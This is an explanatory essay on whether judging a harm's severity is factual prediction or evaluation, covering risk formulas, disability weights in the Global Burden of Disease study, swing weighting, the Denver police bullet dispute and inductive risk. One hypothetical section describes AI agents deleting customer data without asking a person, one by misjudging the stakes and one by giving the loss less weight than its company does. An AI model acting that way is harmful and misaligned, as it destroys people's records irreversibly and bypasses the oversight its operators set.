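# Whether Judging How Bad a Harm Is Counts as Factual Estimation or Evaluation

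## What a judgment of severity contains

Severity is how bad a harm is if it occurs. Manufacturers estimate it when they decide which product faults to fix first, and public authorities do so when they decide which chemicals or machines need a licence. An AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks on its own, estimates it when deciding whether an action is safe enough to take without asking a person.

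A judgment of severity combines a prediction of what people will lose with a weighing of how much that loss matters, although people usually express it as one word or number. Philosophers, lawyers and risk analysts (specialists who estimate the dangers of technologies) disagree about how far the two can be separated. The disagreement matters in practice because someone who rates a harm's severity too low may be mistaken about the facts or may care too little about the people affected, and these faults need different remedies.

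### Harm, probability and risk

A harm is a loss or setback to someone. Calling something a loss means comparing it with a better baseline, which may be how the person would have fared otherwise or how she should have fared. The choice of baseline affects how many people count as harmed. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Hansson (2004) imagines 1,000 people exposed to a chemical that raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0 to 1.5 percent. About fifteen of them fall ill, but about ten would have fallen ill without the chemical, so compared with no exposure, it harms about five. Writers on AI make a similar comparison when they speak of "marginal risk". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the risk that a model's release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

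"Risk" is a slippery word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common technical uses of it. Lung cancer is a risk, in the sense of an unwanted event; so is smoking, in the sense of a cause; and people also say "risk" when they mean the bare probability. The standard meaning in risk analysis, which came in with the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, is a product:

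$$\text{risk} = \text{probability} \times \text{severity}$$

Probability is how likely the harm is, from 0 to 1. Severity is a separate input, and the encyclopedia's numbers illustrate why analysts need to keep it that way. If severity is measured by the number of deaths, a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies has a risk of 0.001 expected deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die has a risk of 0.0005. The second prospect carries half the risk, although the event is fifty times as severe. A cautious person might still prefer the first because she wants above all to avoid large disasters, but she could not state that preference if she had only the product of probability and severity.

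Safety engineers define risk a little more loosely. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines it as a "combination" of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be, without requiring that the two be multiplied. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) reports that many international standards on product risk descend from this guide, and applies the definition to AI. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the online text of the definitions in the EU's AI Act, repeats the guide's definition almost word for word. Neither the guide nor Article 3 defines severity. Article 3 later refers to "serious harm" to health, property or the environment, but it contains no test for "serious".

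In practice, people often combine the two inputs. Hansson observes that risk analysts sometimes treat the product, probability included, as a numerical measure of severity. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for example, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to distribute probabilities over a scale of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for each of 24 AI risks over five years. Dangerous capabilities in AI systems and competitive races between developers had the same mean severity, 3.49, but the experts gave the first a 21.5 percent chance of reaching the catastrophic level and the second 16.6 percent. The mean is an *expected* severity, which already includes likelihood, whereas severity in the strict sense is how bad a harm is, given that it has happened.

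Even so, judging how bad a harm would be "if it occurs" takes a great deal of prediction. One of the encyclopedia's examples is a bridge that has to carry a single, very heavy transport, with a 50 percent chance of falling unless someone reinforces it first. The 50 percent is the probability. Judging the severity of the collapse also requires estimating who would be on the bridge, how many of them would die, and how long the town would have to do without a crossing. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, avoids this problem by describing each possible outcome $x$ completely. Theorists give each outcome a probability $p(x)$ and a value $u(x)$, then add up the products $p(x) \cdot u(x)$, so all the prediction goes into $p$ and all the valuing into $u$. Nobody who fills in a risk form has complete outcomes to work with, so some of the prediction ends up under "severity". Considerations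 of severity can also end up under probability. ISO/IEC's guide puts the possibility of *limiting* a harm there, though limiting a harm normally makes it less severe rather than less likely.

### Three answers

A factual claim is about what is or will be the case, such as "If the bridge falls, 3,000 commuters will have to take a detour for a year." This claim may be false or impossible to check beforehand, but its truth does not depend on how much anyone minds detours. An evaluative claim is about how good or bad something is, or how much it should count. An example is "A year of detours is a small loss compared with a single death," which traffic data cannot settle.

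So which kind of claim is "the collapse would be a severe harm"?

Some hold that a judgment of severity is factual, because severity is an amount of something and to judge it is to estimate that amount. Hansson finds this idea in all the major variants of technological risk analysis, which use what he calls objectivist utilities, values that analysts read off an objective quantity such as the number of dead. ISO/IEC's guide also fits this view. The analyst first estimates severity and probability, and somebody considers "the current values of society" only afterwards, when deciding whether the risk is tolerable. There is good sense in this view, because once people have agreed on a scale, whether an event killed more than a million people is a question of fact that an assessor can get wrong.

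Others hold that a judgment of severity is evaluative. Hansson also describes the severity term as a measure of "disvalue", or negative value, which favors this view. Two people can agree on every death, every euro and every day of detour and still disagree about whether the harm was severe, even though no facts remain in dispute. Someone who takes this view would add that the scale they agreed on was also a choice. Analysts commonly count deaths, but they could count injuries or years of life lost, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each measure of severity produces a different measure of risk.

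The remaining answer is that a judgment of severity combines an estimate, which can be right or wrong about the world, with a weighing that the estimate does not settle. Most people would probably agree on reflection, but they could still disagree about whether the two components can be separated. They might be separable, or "severe" might be a word like "cruel", which seems to describe and condemn at the same time.

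### The simplest model

Suppose, for now, that the components separate. The simplest way to write the mixture down is

$$S = \sum_k w_k L_k$$

$S$ is the severity, and $k$ indexes the kinds of loss, such as deaths, injuries, money and time. $L_k$ is the predicted amount of loss of kind $k$, in whatever unit suits it. $w_k$ is the weight, or how many points of badness one unit of that loss contributes. The sign $\sum$ means that the products of weight and amount are added across all kinds. If the bridge's collapse would kill 2 people at 1,000 points each and send 3,000 commuters on a detour at 0.1 points each (the weights and amounts are invented), then $S$ = 2,000 + 300 = 2,300. With the 50 percent chance of collapse, the risk is 0.5 × 2,300 = 1,150.

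Outcome prediction supplies the $L$ terms by estimating who will lose something, how much, for how long, and how reversibly. Together, official lists include most of these factors. The United Nations, in its Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, tells companies to judge the severity of an impact by its "scale, scope and irremediable character". The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Severe Human Rights Impact* explains scope as the number of people affected and irremediability as how easily they could get back what they had. Neither mentions duration, but the European Parliament included it in a draft of the AI Act, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces. In that draft, a "significant risk" depended on severity, intensity, probability and duration, and on whether the effects fell on one person or many. The final Article 3 does not include that definition. The *Risk Lexicon*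 from the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards also considers reversibility, describing four severity categories that depend partly on whether, and how far, a person recovers from an injury. It tells assessors to change the category where they find it necessary.

One item on the UN list, "scale", seems to be more an evaluation than a prediction. The Reporting Framework explains scale as the *gravity* of the impact. Gravity is hardly measurable, and the word is close to a synonym for severity.

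The weights $w$ can differ even where the predicted losses $L$ are equal. Besides the leukaemia case, Hansson imagines a chemical that gives five people in a thousand a liver cancer that almost nobody gets otherwise. Both chemicals cause five extra cancers. Doctors can identify the five liver cancer victims, but nobody can tell the five extra leukaemia patients from the ten who would have been ill regardless. Hansson reports that societies pay far more to save people they can identify than to save the same number of "statistical" lives, and he thinks this is hard to defend, since the suffering seems to be the same.

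A severity scale contains weights even if nobody writes them down. On the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, more than a million deaths counts as catastrophic, and so does more than $100 billion in damage. Treating those two thresholds as equal prices a death at $100,000. The researchers did not intend this, and they warn in a footnote that the thresholds at one level may not be equivalent. A permanent authoritarian regime is also at the top level, for example, but they note that it might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Still, anyone who adds up answers on such a scale uses the exchange rates built into it. The scale also had no column for harms to animals or to AI systems, and leaving out a kind of loss has the same effect on $S$ as giving it a weight of zero. For AI systems, the researchers asked the experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights, which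 the experts found difficult.

The model is crude. It treats fifty deaths as fifty times as bad as one, but the cautious person from the earlier example might well want a term that grows faster than the number of deaths. It also assumes that $L$ can be filled in without a value judgment. The model is still useful because it represents the two kinds of error separately.

### One deleted volume, two errors

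In a hypothetical case, a company lets an AI agent tidy up its cloud storage. The agent may delete a storage volume, a block of disk space that holds data, but it must ask a person first if the severity of the deletion would exceed 50. The only loss at issue is customers permanently losing their records, and the correct weight is 1 point per customer. The volume in question holds the records of 100 customers.

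| | Customers who lose records | Weight per customer | Severity | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 100 | 1 | 100 | Ask first |
| Agent A's estimate | 10 | 1 | 10 | Delete |
| Agent B's estimate | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | Delete |

Both agents arrive at 10 and delete the volume without asking, so a supervisor who sees only the deletion cannot tell which estimate led to it. Agent A underestimated the harm because it predicted the outcome wrongly, an error of *misjudged stakes*. Agent B predicted the outcome correctly but gave the loss too little weight, which is an error of *misweighted values*.

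An accurate list of the customers on the volume would prevent Agent A from repeating the deletion, but not Agent B. Agent A would multiply 100 by 1, get 100, and ask before deleting. Agent B already had the right number, so it would still get 10 and delete. At 0.1 points a customer, it would also delete a volume with 500 customers, because their total is exactly 50 and the rule applies only above 50. Better information can correct an agent's estimate of the stakes, but it doesn't change how much weight the agent gives them. To change what Agent B does, someone has to change that weight or take the decision away from it.

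This depends on Agent B's knowing what the loss is. If it had used 0.1 because it believed that most customers kept copies elsewhere, the low weight would have rested on a prediction, and learning that the copies didn't exist would have corrected it. But in the example, Agent B expects 100 customers to lose their records permanently and still counts each of them as a tenth of a point.

An error about probability would be different again. Suppose an agent puts the severity at 100 but wrongly sees only a 10 percent chance that anyone still needs the volume. It calculates a risk of 10, as the others did, but it must still ask because the company tied its rule to severity. If the company had tied the rule to risk, with the same threshold of 50, this agent would also have deleted the volume.

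The example also stipulates that 1 is the correct weight. The number of customers can be checked against a list, but somebody has to supply the standard for the weight, which could be market prices, a survey, an official's decision, the company's instructions, the law or a moral theory. If no such standard makes 0.1 wrong, Agent B has made no error and merely disagrees with the people it works for.

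## How consequences are given a degree of badness

The simplest way to turn a predicted loss into a degree of badness is to count deaths, giving each death a weight of 1 and every other loss a weight of 0. Risk analysts have good reasons to like this measure, since anyone can check the count after an accident and analysts can add up the results for different kinds of accidents. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, imagines an operation with a 1 percent chance of an accident that kills five people and a 2 percent chance of another accident that kills one. Multiplying each number of deaths by its probability and adding the results gives 0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.07 expected deaths. The same calculation over every type of accident in a nuclear power plant gives one figure for the plant.

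But counting deaths leaves out a great deal. An accident that blinds forty people and kills nobody scores zero, and the death of a child scores the same as the death of someone who had a month to live. In *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000), Hansson adds harms that are virtually impossible to quantify, such as cultural impoverishment, social isolation and tension between social classes. Analysts who compare risks pick factors they can quantify, such as expected deaths and economic losses, and leave out the others. A total also doesn't show who bears a risk for whose benefit. Hansson describes a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic advantages to the population outweigh its health risks, but whose neighbours bear the whole health risk and receive a much smaller share of the money.

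Anyone who ranks hazards by the number of deaths in effect ignores the other losses, even though an analyst could fairly say that the count was only meant to measure deaths. *Philosophical issues related to risks and values* (2018) makes the related point that controversies over the limited scope of risk assessments are evaluative as well as descriptive.

### Multiplying by probability

Hansson also objects to the multiplication itself. A 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people die and a 1 in 10 chance that 10 people die both come to one expected death. An analyst who judges risks by this product has to call them equally serious, but Hansson thinks there can be moral reasons to take one more seriously than the other, and he calls the method "normatively controversial". Advocates of precaution, for instance, would prioritize preventing the larger accident.

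He quotes a risk analyst on the worst reactor meltdown that people in the field normally considered. It would kill 50,000 people and had a probability of 1 in 100 million per reactor per year. That is 0.0005 expected deaths per reactor per year, about two percent of the average health effects of reactor accidents. The arithmetic may be correct, but it doesn't show that a society should worry about 50,000 deaths only in proportion to that figure.

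The usual argument for multiplying a harm's probability by its severity relies on large numbers of cases. Suppose the expected number of traffic deaths in a region is 300 a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, random variation averages out, so if the estimates are right, about 100 more people will die each year without the rule. Hansson agrees that in a case like this, minimising expected deaths is a fairly safe way to minimise actual deaths.

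Multiplying the number of deaths by their probability is a much less safe guide to a single decision than to many. If one option carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing fifty people and another a 1 in 10 chance of killing one person, the expected deaths are 0.05 and 0.1. The first option has fewer expected deaths, but someone who chooses it doesn't know that fewer people will die as a result. She might still choose by expected deaths as a policy, because she makes hundreds of similar decisions and expects the bad luck to even out. Hansson accepts this reasoning for decisions such as those about car safety equipment, but not for nuclear war, because no number of other decisions could even out the harm.

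Even where chance evens out, Hansson denies that rationality requires ranking options by probability times severity. In one example, gas is leaking in the machine room of a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only competent repairman, who will have a 90 percent chance of dying in an explosion just after he finishes the job, or release the gas, which exposes 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if they send him in and 10 if they release the gas. Hansson thinks a rational manager may still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. Many people would find that hard to accept, since about ten neighbours would probably die instead. But a manager could refuse without being wrong about any of the numbers.

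Better mathematics can answer some of these objections. Someone who dreads large disasters can keep the multiplication but square the number of deaths. The 1 in 1,000 chance of fifty deaths then scores 0.001 × 2,500 = 2.5 and the 1 in 10 chance of one death scores 0.1, which reverses the order. She could also leave severity alone and replace the probabilities with "decision weights", numbers that depend on the probabilities but need not equal them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several theories of this kind. The best known is prospect theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people actually choose. Either way, she ends up with a single score, and nobody can tell from the score alone whether she adjusted the severity or the probability to reflect her caution. Neither change addresses the repairman's complaint, which is about who has to run the risk.

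### Weights for illness and disability

The best-known attempt to give weights to losses short of death is the Global Burden of Disease Study (GBD), an international project that estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury. Its unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), or one lost year of healthy life. One of the DALY's two components measures early deaths. Researchers calculate it by multiplying the number of deaths at each age by the years that people of that age could still expect to live. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* that analysts take those remaining years from one of two baselines, a standard table or local life expectancy. In a country where most people die young, a death at fifty is a larger loss by the standard table than by local life expectancy.

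The other component is years lived with disability, or YLD:

$$\text{YLD} = N \times w$$

Here $N$ is the number of people living with a condition during the year, and $w$ is the condition's disability weight, from 0 (full health) to 1 (a loss equivalent to death). If 1,000 people live for a year with a condition that has a weight of 0.1, the burden is 100 years, the same as 100 years of life lost to early death. The formula is the severity formula with one weight per condition. It also treats ten years of blindness for one person as equal to one year of blindness for each of ten people.

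Epidemiologists can estimate the number of cases, $N$, by counting patients. No instrument measures where deafness falls on a scale from full health to death, so they get this weight, $w$, by asking people, and the way they ask has changed.

*Review of disability weight studies* (Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues, 2014) reports that ten medical experts valued 483 health states for the 1996 edition. They valued a small subset using the *person trade-off*, a question that compares benefits to two groups of people. For example, a judge might have to say how many people would need to be cured of blindness for a year to equal the value of keeping 600 people alive for that year. If she answers 1,000, her weight for blindness is 600 / 1,000 = 0.6. The panel then placed nearly all the other states on a visual scale, using the subset as reference points. The person trade-off is openly a question about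 priorities, because the judge has to decide which group should get the help.

In *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (2012), Salomon, Vos and colleagues surveyed the public instead of a panel and asked a different question. They surveyed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, in person or by telephone, and another 16,328 through an open website. Respondents read short descriptions, in everyday language, of two imaginary people with different health problems and said which person was healthier. Those in the household surveys judged fifteen pairs each. The researchers used the answers to derive weights for 220 health states.

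A statistical model turned the 379,492 answers into distances between conditions. It placed two conditions far apart when nearly everyone called the same person healthier, and close together when respondents split evenly. But this scale doesn't show where full health or death belongs, and the researchers could have stretched or shrunk it without contradicting any answer. To fix the ends, they gave some of the web respondents extra questions about 30 of the conditions, asking them to compare the overall health benefits of different programmes that saved lives or prevented disease.

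The study still judged how bad disability was compared with death by asking people to compare benefits to different groups, much as had been done in the 1990s. It used a broad sample to order the conditions but a much narrower one for the comparison with death. The narrower sample consisted of volunteers on a website, 93 percent of whom had higher education.

### What happened to blindness

In the older weights, blindness stood at 0.60. Salomon and colleagues' survey put it at 0.195, with an uncertainty interval from 0.132 to 0.272. *Global, regional, and national years lived with disability due to blindness*, which uses the 2019 edition of the GBD, gives 0.187. The burden of 1,000 blind people over one year falls accordingly:

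| GBD weights | Weight for blindness | Calculation | Burden in YLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | 0.600 | 1,000 × 0.600 | 600 |
| 2010 | 0.195 | 1,000 × 0.195 | 195 |
| 2019 | 0.187 | 1,000 × 0.187 | 187 |

The burden fell by two thirds between the first row and the second, although the same 1,000 people still couldn't see. *The Lancet Global Health Commission on Global Eye Health* notes that the apparent global importance of cataracts fell substantially as a result. *The economic impact of sight loss and blindness in the UK* puts the burden of British sight loss in 2013 at more than 200,000 DALYs with the older weights and at 81,033 with those of 2010. It prices a DALY at £88,825, so the choice of weights changed the estimated cost by more than £10 billion.

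The most likely explanation is the wording of the question. The older study had not clearly separated health from well-being, whereas the 2010 survey asked only who was healthier. According to *The Peter Watson Memorial Lecture "Vision for the World"*, many respondents answered that blind people were perfectly healthy and just couldn't see. That is a sensible answer to the question, but we learn little from it about how bad they thought it would be to go blind. The lecture also reports that the World Health Organization later revised the weight to 0.338, which would give the same 1,000 people a burden of 338.

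Salomon and colleagues say, more cautiously, that the change from well-being to health could partly explain the lower weight. The *Lancet Global Health* commission lists other differences between studies, including who the judges were, how researchers described the condition and which valuation method they used. Since the GBD changed all of these at once, nobody can say how much of the fall the wording caused. Some weights rose, with untreated epilepsy going from 0.15 to 0.42 and acute low back pain from 0.06 to 0.27, so respondents weren't simply more relaxed about illness than the doctors had been.

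Later editions kept the question and added respondents. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* puts the total at over 60,000 members of the public. The weight for blindness then changed by less than 0.01. Salomon and colleagues (2015) pooled the new surveys with the answers from 2010, so this small change is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. Still, the contrast with the earlier fall of 0.4 suggests that a weight depends a good deal on what researchers ask and how.

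### Is a loss of health a fact?

Salomon and colleagues wanted their weights to measure *health loss* rather than *welfare loss*, the damage to a person's life as a whole. They point out that the same loss of health can do more damage in a country without health or disability insurance, where more depends on money and help from others. On this view, a blind lawyer with a good income and devoted friends may have an excellent life, but a measure of health should still record her loss of sight, regardless of how well she copes.

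If health loss is an amount of something, careful observers in different places should roughly agree about it, and they largely did. Each survey's results had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores had a perfect linear relationship, rising and falling together.) Even the Tanzanian sample, which had the least schooling, had a correlation of 0.89 with the highly educated web sample. This is good evidence that disability weights don't express only local attitudes.

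This agreement is weaker evidence that the weights are facts. People may agree because they perceive the same quantity or because they care about the same things, and the researchers concluded that the answers seemed to reflect "common values". The health economist Erik Nord objected in 2013 that the meaning of the new weights was unclear and that the study had overstated international agreement. Blindness supports his complaint about meaning, since one respondent may take "healthier" to mean free of disease and another, able to do more. The study's limitations also give some support to his complaint about agreement. The household surveys contained no questions about saving lives, so the researchers could not say whether people in different countries would make similar trade-offs between disability and death. They also acknowledge that their brief descriptions may have made the answers look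 more consistent.

In *Health, well-being, and measuring the burden of disease* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman, a friendlier critic, defends measuring the burden of disease by its consequences for health, against John Broome, who would measure it by consequences for well-being. But in *Valuing Health* (2015), Hausman argues that scales of this kind measure the value of health states, not the quantity of health in them. Health has many dimensions, such as sight, movement, pain and mood. Someone who is worse off than another person in every dimension is less healthy, and no further judgment is needed. If one person can't see and the other can't bend without pain, an examination will establish both facts but not which of them is less healthy overall. To answer that, someone has to decide how much seeing matters compared with bending.

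This seems to be the stronger position. In the 2010 weights, blindness came just below moderate diarrhoea (0.202) and well below chronic back pain with leg pain (0.374). It is hard to see what medical discovery could show that order to be correct. Dependence on heroin and other opioids had a weight of 0.641, and Salomon and colleagues suspect that naming drugs in the descriptions led some respondents to express disapproval as well as their view of the person's health. They treat this as a possible bias, which implies that there is a better answer. But that answer could be a more careful evaluation, one that considers pain and lost abilities and leaves aside the law and morals of drug use. Even when the question is restricted to health, people still have to evaluate how bad each condition is.

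Older DALY calculations also included two choices that were much more obviously about values. *Age-weighting* made a year of life in young adulthood count for more than a year in infancy or old age. *Discounting* made a healthy year count for less the further it lay in the future. At the 3 percent annual rate then in use, a healthy year thirty years away counted for about 0.41 of a present one. Turner and colleagues report that the GBD no longer applies either of them to its estimates of disease burden. Treating a year of life at 8, 28 and 88 as equal is also a moral position, though perhaps an easier one to defend. Age-weighting and discounting were simple to remove because they were separate numbers in the formula, so anyone who disagreed with them could recalculate without them. Nobody can remove the value judgment from the 0.195 weight for blindness in the same way, because that number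 already combines what respondents understood about the condition with how much they thought it mattered.

### Why a weight needs a range

A disability weight sits on a scale with fixed ends, full health and death, but many weights that people use in ordinary decisions have no such scale. For example, a manager who says that "safety counts twice as much as delay" has not said how much safety she would give up to avoid a given delay.

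Decision analysts use *swing weighting* to compare different kinds of loss. The method builds on the theory that Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). The analyst writes down the best and worst possible results for each kind of loss. The client then imagines every loss at its worst and chooses the one she would most like to move to its best. That improvement, or "swing", gets 100 points. She scores the other swings against it, and the analyst divides each score by the total so that the weights add up to 1.

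Suppose that the town with the weak bridge is choosing between repair plans, which differ in how many workers they would injure and how many days they would close the road. The council thinks that one injury is as bad as ten days of closure, and it never changes its mind about this. At first, its engineers expect that the worst plan would injure two workers. Later they discover that it could injure twenty. The longest closure is 100 days in both cases. (All the numbers are invented.)

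| Range of injuries | Badness of the full range of injuries, in days of closure | Badness of the full range of closure, in days | Weight of injuries | Weight of closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 20 | 100 | 20 / 120 = 0.17 | 100 / 120 = 0.83 |
| 0 to 20 | 200 | 100 | 200 / 300 = 0.67 | 100 / 300 = 0.33 |

The weight of injuries rises from 0.17 to 0.67 only because the engineers' forecast has changed. The council cares about an injury exactly as much as before. To understand a weight of 0.17, one must know how many injuries it covers, which is a factual question.

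An easy mistake at this point is to enter the new range into the town's spreadsheet but keep the old weights. The 0.17 would then cover twenty injuries instead of two, so each injury would count for a tenth of what it did, the same as one day of closure. Suppose one plan would injure five workers and close the road for 20 days, and another would injure two workers and close it for 30. By the council's own standard, the plans score 5 × 10 + 20 = 70 and 2 × 10 + 30 = 50, so it should choose the second. With the old weights, the spreadsheet would score them 25 and 32, and the town would choose the first plan, which injures three more workers than the second.

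The council could avoid this by stating its weights per unit, as the severity formula does, and always treating ten days of closure as equal to one injury, but only if each additional unit is as bad as the last. One day's closure may be a nuisance, while a hundred days may put the shops beside the bridge out of business. The average badness of a day then depends on how long the closure lasts, so the council has to predict its length before it can choose a sensible weight.

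## How risk analysts assign prediction and weighing to different people

In the town with the weak bridge, engineers forecast the injuries and the days of closure, and the council decided how many days of closure were as bad as one injury. Many risk analysts recommend dividing public decisions this way. They think people who know the facts should predict what will be lost, and people who answer to the public should decide how much each loss counts. One of the best-known tests of this idea concerned police ammunition.

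### The Denver bullets

In 1974, the police department of Denver, Colorado, decided to replace the round-nosed bullets in its handguns. It argued that the bullets had too little "stopping effectiveness", the ability to incapacitate a person so that he can't fire back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet that flattens on impact. He said it would stop people more effectively, penetrate less and be less likely to ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that the new bullets were illegal "dum-dum" bullets and would injure people more badly than the old ones. The city held public hearings, and both sides turned to ballistics experts for support.

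The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who describe the case in *Science, Values, and Human Judgment* (1976), thought the hearings had confused a question of value, what a police bullet ought to accomplish, with a question of fact, what particular bullets do when they hit someone. Everybody argued for or against each bullet as a whole, so it was hard to tell why anyone preferred one. Policy makers were making judgments about ballistics that they weren't qualified to make, while ballistics experts were making policy and doing it poorly.

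Hammond and Adelman first found that the policy makers cared about three characteristics of a bullet, which were stopping effectiveness, severity of injury and threat to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated bullets on each characteristic, while officials and the public supplied the weights. Hammond usually found people's weights by having them judge a long series of cases and then using regression, a statistical method, to work out how strongly each characteristic had influenced each person's judgments. This has an advantage over asking people for their weights, because people apply their own weights inconsistently. In experiments that Berndt Brehmer described in 1976, pairs of people who started with conflicting weights gradually adopted similar ones but kept disagreeing because they applied the new weights inconsistently.

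The last step was to multiply each rating by its weight and add up the results, much as in the severity formula. Hammond and Adelman gave the characteristics equal weights. They recommended a bullet that the experts had rated higher in stopping effectiveness, less likely to cause serious injury, and less dangerous to bystanders than the department's standard bullet. The police and the city council accepted it, and the police began using it. Such a bullet was possible because stopping effectiveness depends largely on the width of the entry wound, while the danger to bystanders depends largely on how far the bullet penetrates.

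The agreement owed a good deal to the bullet itself. It was better than the old one on all three counts, so any set of positive weights would have favoured it over the old one, and people with very different values could accept it for their own reasons. The weights mattered only for choosing among the possible replacements. There, equal weights were less neutral than they sound, because the experts' ratings for injury and for threat to bystanders rose and fell together almost perfectly. Giving a third of the weight to each characteristic therefore comes close to counting one consideration twice. A table with invented ratings, in which higher is always better, shows how this can change the result:

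| Bullet | Stopping effectiveness | Avoiding injury | Sparing bystanders | Score with a third each | Score with the last two sharing half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old bullet | 30 | 50 | 50 | 43 | 40 |
| Bullet X | 90 | 40 | 40 | 57 | 65 |
| Bullet Y | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Both replacements rate better than the old bullet under either weighting. But Y rates best if each characteristic gets a third of the weight, and X rates best if injury and threat to bystanders together get half. The experts cannot choose between these weightings by studying the bullets more closely. As with swing weighting, what each weight means depends on the range of ratings it covers.

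### Was the severity of an injury a fact?

The ballistics experts were asked to rate "severity of injury" as one more technical property, expressed as a bullet's probability of causing serious injury. Part of that task was prediction, since a specialist can estimate how deep a bullet will go, which organs it may reach and how likely the person is to survive. Even these estimates were difficult. According to the National Institute of Law Enforcement and Criminal Justice's *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, some medical examiners in the wider American debate saw no difference between the wounds made by different types of bullet.

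Someone also had to decide which injuries were serious. Hausman's point about health applies here too, because a wound's width and depth can vary separately, as they did in Denver. One bullet may destroy a man's shoulder without endangering his life, while another may make a narrow, deep wound that will either kill him or heal completely. Nobody can use ballistics to determine which injury is more severe.

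The experts seem to have treated deep wounds as the serious ones, since their ratings for injury followed their ratings for threat to bystanders, which depended largely on penetration. That may well be right, because deep wounds are often fatal. But the opponents had objected to expanding bullets, which make wide wounds. Someone who thought wide wounds especially cruel could fairly complain that the experts had decided against her while appearing to report a measurement.

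Hammond and Adelman could have reduced this problem by asking the experts to estimate the chance of death, the chance of permanent disability and the likely number of weeks in hospital. Officials could then have weighed those outcomes against each other. This would have left the experts with less weighing to do, although they would still have needed a definition of disability.

### Assessment and management

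The US National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, recommended a similar division for chemicals and other hazards in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). Its committee worried that agencies might slant their scientific findings to suit policies they had already chosen. It therefore distinguished *risk assessment*, which estimates the harm a hazard will do, from *risk management*, which decides what to do about it.

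Risk assessment has four steps. Assessors ask whether a substance can cause a given kind of harm, how the harm varies with the dose, and how much of the substance people encounter. They then combine the answers into an estimate of the harm to a population. Risk managers consider this estimate together with costs, the law, the technical options and public concerns. In the severity formula, assessors supply the amounts of loss, $L$, and managers supply the weights, $w$.

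The committee did not recommend putting assessors and managers in separate organisations. It also accepted that assessors rely on more than facts, because they often have to choose between plausible assumptions when evidence runs out, for example when they use results from animals given very high doses to predict what very low doses will do to people. The committee wanted agencies to write guidelines for these choices in advance, so that nobody could adjust the assumptions to get a convenient answer in a particular case.

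Another weakness of the division is that somebody must decide which losses to predict before the assessors can start. If a factory's neighbours are worried about miscarriages and the decline of their town, an excellent estimate of cancer deaths will not tell them what they want to know. A guide that the National Academies published with a report on risk communication addresses this under the heading "Laypeople and Experts Are Solving Different Problems".

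In *Understanding Risk* (1996), another committee of the National Research Council revised the 1983 scheme for this reason. It had found that a technically sound assessment could still be useless for a decision if it addressed the wrong question or left out harms that mattered to the people affected. It recommended an "analytic-deliberative" process, in which officials, scientists and affected people discuss the problem from the beginning, scientists analyse the questions this raises, and the results lead to more discussion. Scientists would still make the estimates, but affected people would help choose what to estimate, so the neighbours could ask about miscarriages before the assessors had spent two years on cancer.

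### How much evidence is enough?

Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, discusses a "science court", a panel of judges who rule on disputed factual claims. Mazur imagines an opponent of apple juice arguing before it that drinking five gallons a year is harmful, and says that it is intrinsically difficult to demonstrate that an effect is absent. The judges will therefore have to decide how much evidence is enough, even if everyone has agreed on which losses to predict and every value statement has been removed from the claim.

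The philosopher Richard Rudner built a well-known argument on this problem. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, sets aside three more common arguments, which are that having a science at all involves a value judgment, that scientists use values to choose their problems, and that they are human beings whose predilections affect whatever they do. All three could be true even if scientific reasoning itself required no values. Rudner's own argument was meant to show that it does require them:

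1. Scientists, in their work as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. Scientists, in their work as scientists, therefore make value judgments.

Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. We would want much stronger evidence about the drug, because a mistake could kill someone. Philosophers call this the argument from *inductive risk*. Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, together with how bad each error would be.

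Decision theory gives a simple version of the fourth step. Let $p$ be the probability that the hypothesis is true, $C_A$ the cost of accepting it if it is false, and $C_R$ the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting it has an expected cost of $(1-p) \cdot C_A$, and rejecting it has an expected cost of $p \cdot C_R$. Accepting is the better choice if

$$p > \frac{C_A}{C_A + C_R}$$

If the two errors are equally bad, as they might be for belt buckles, a scientist should treat the hypothesis as true when its probability is above 0.5. If approving a dangerous drug is 99 times as bad as rejecting a safe one, the probability must exceed 0.99. Values affect this threshold, but not whether the drug contains a lethal dose.

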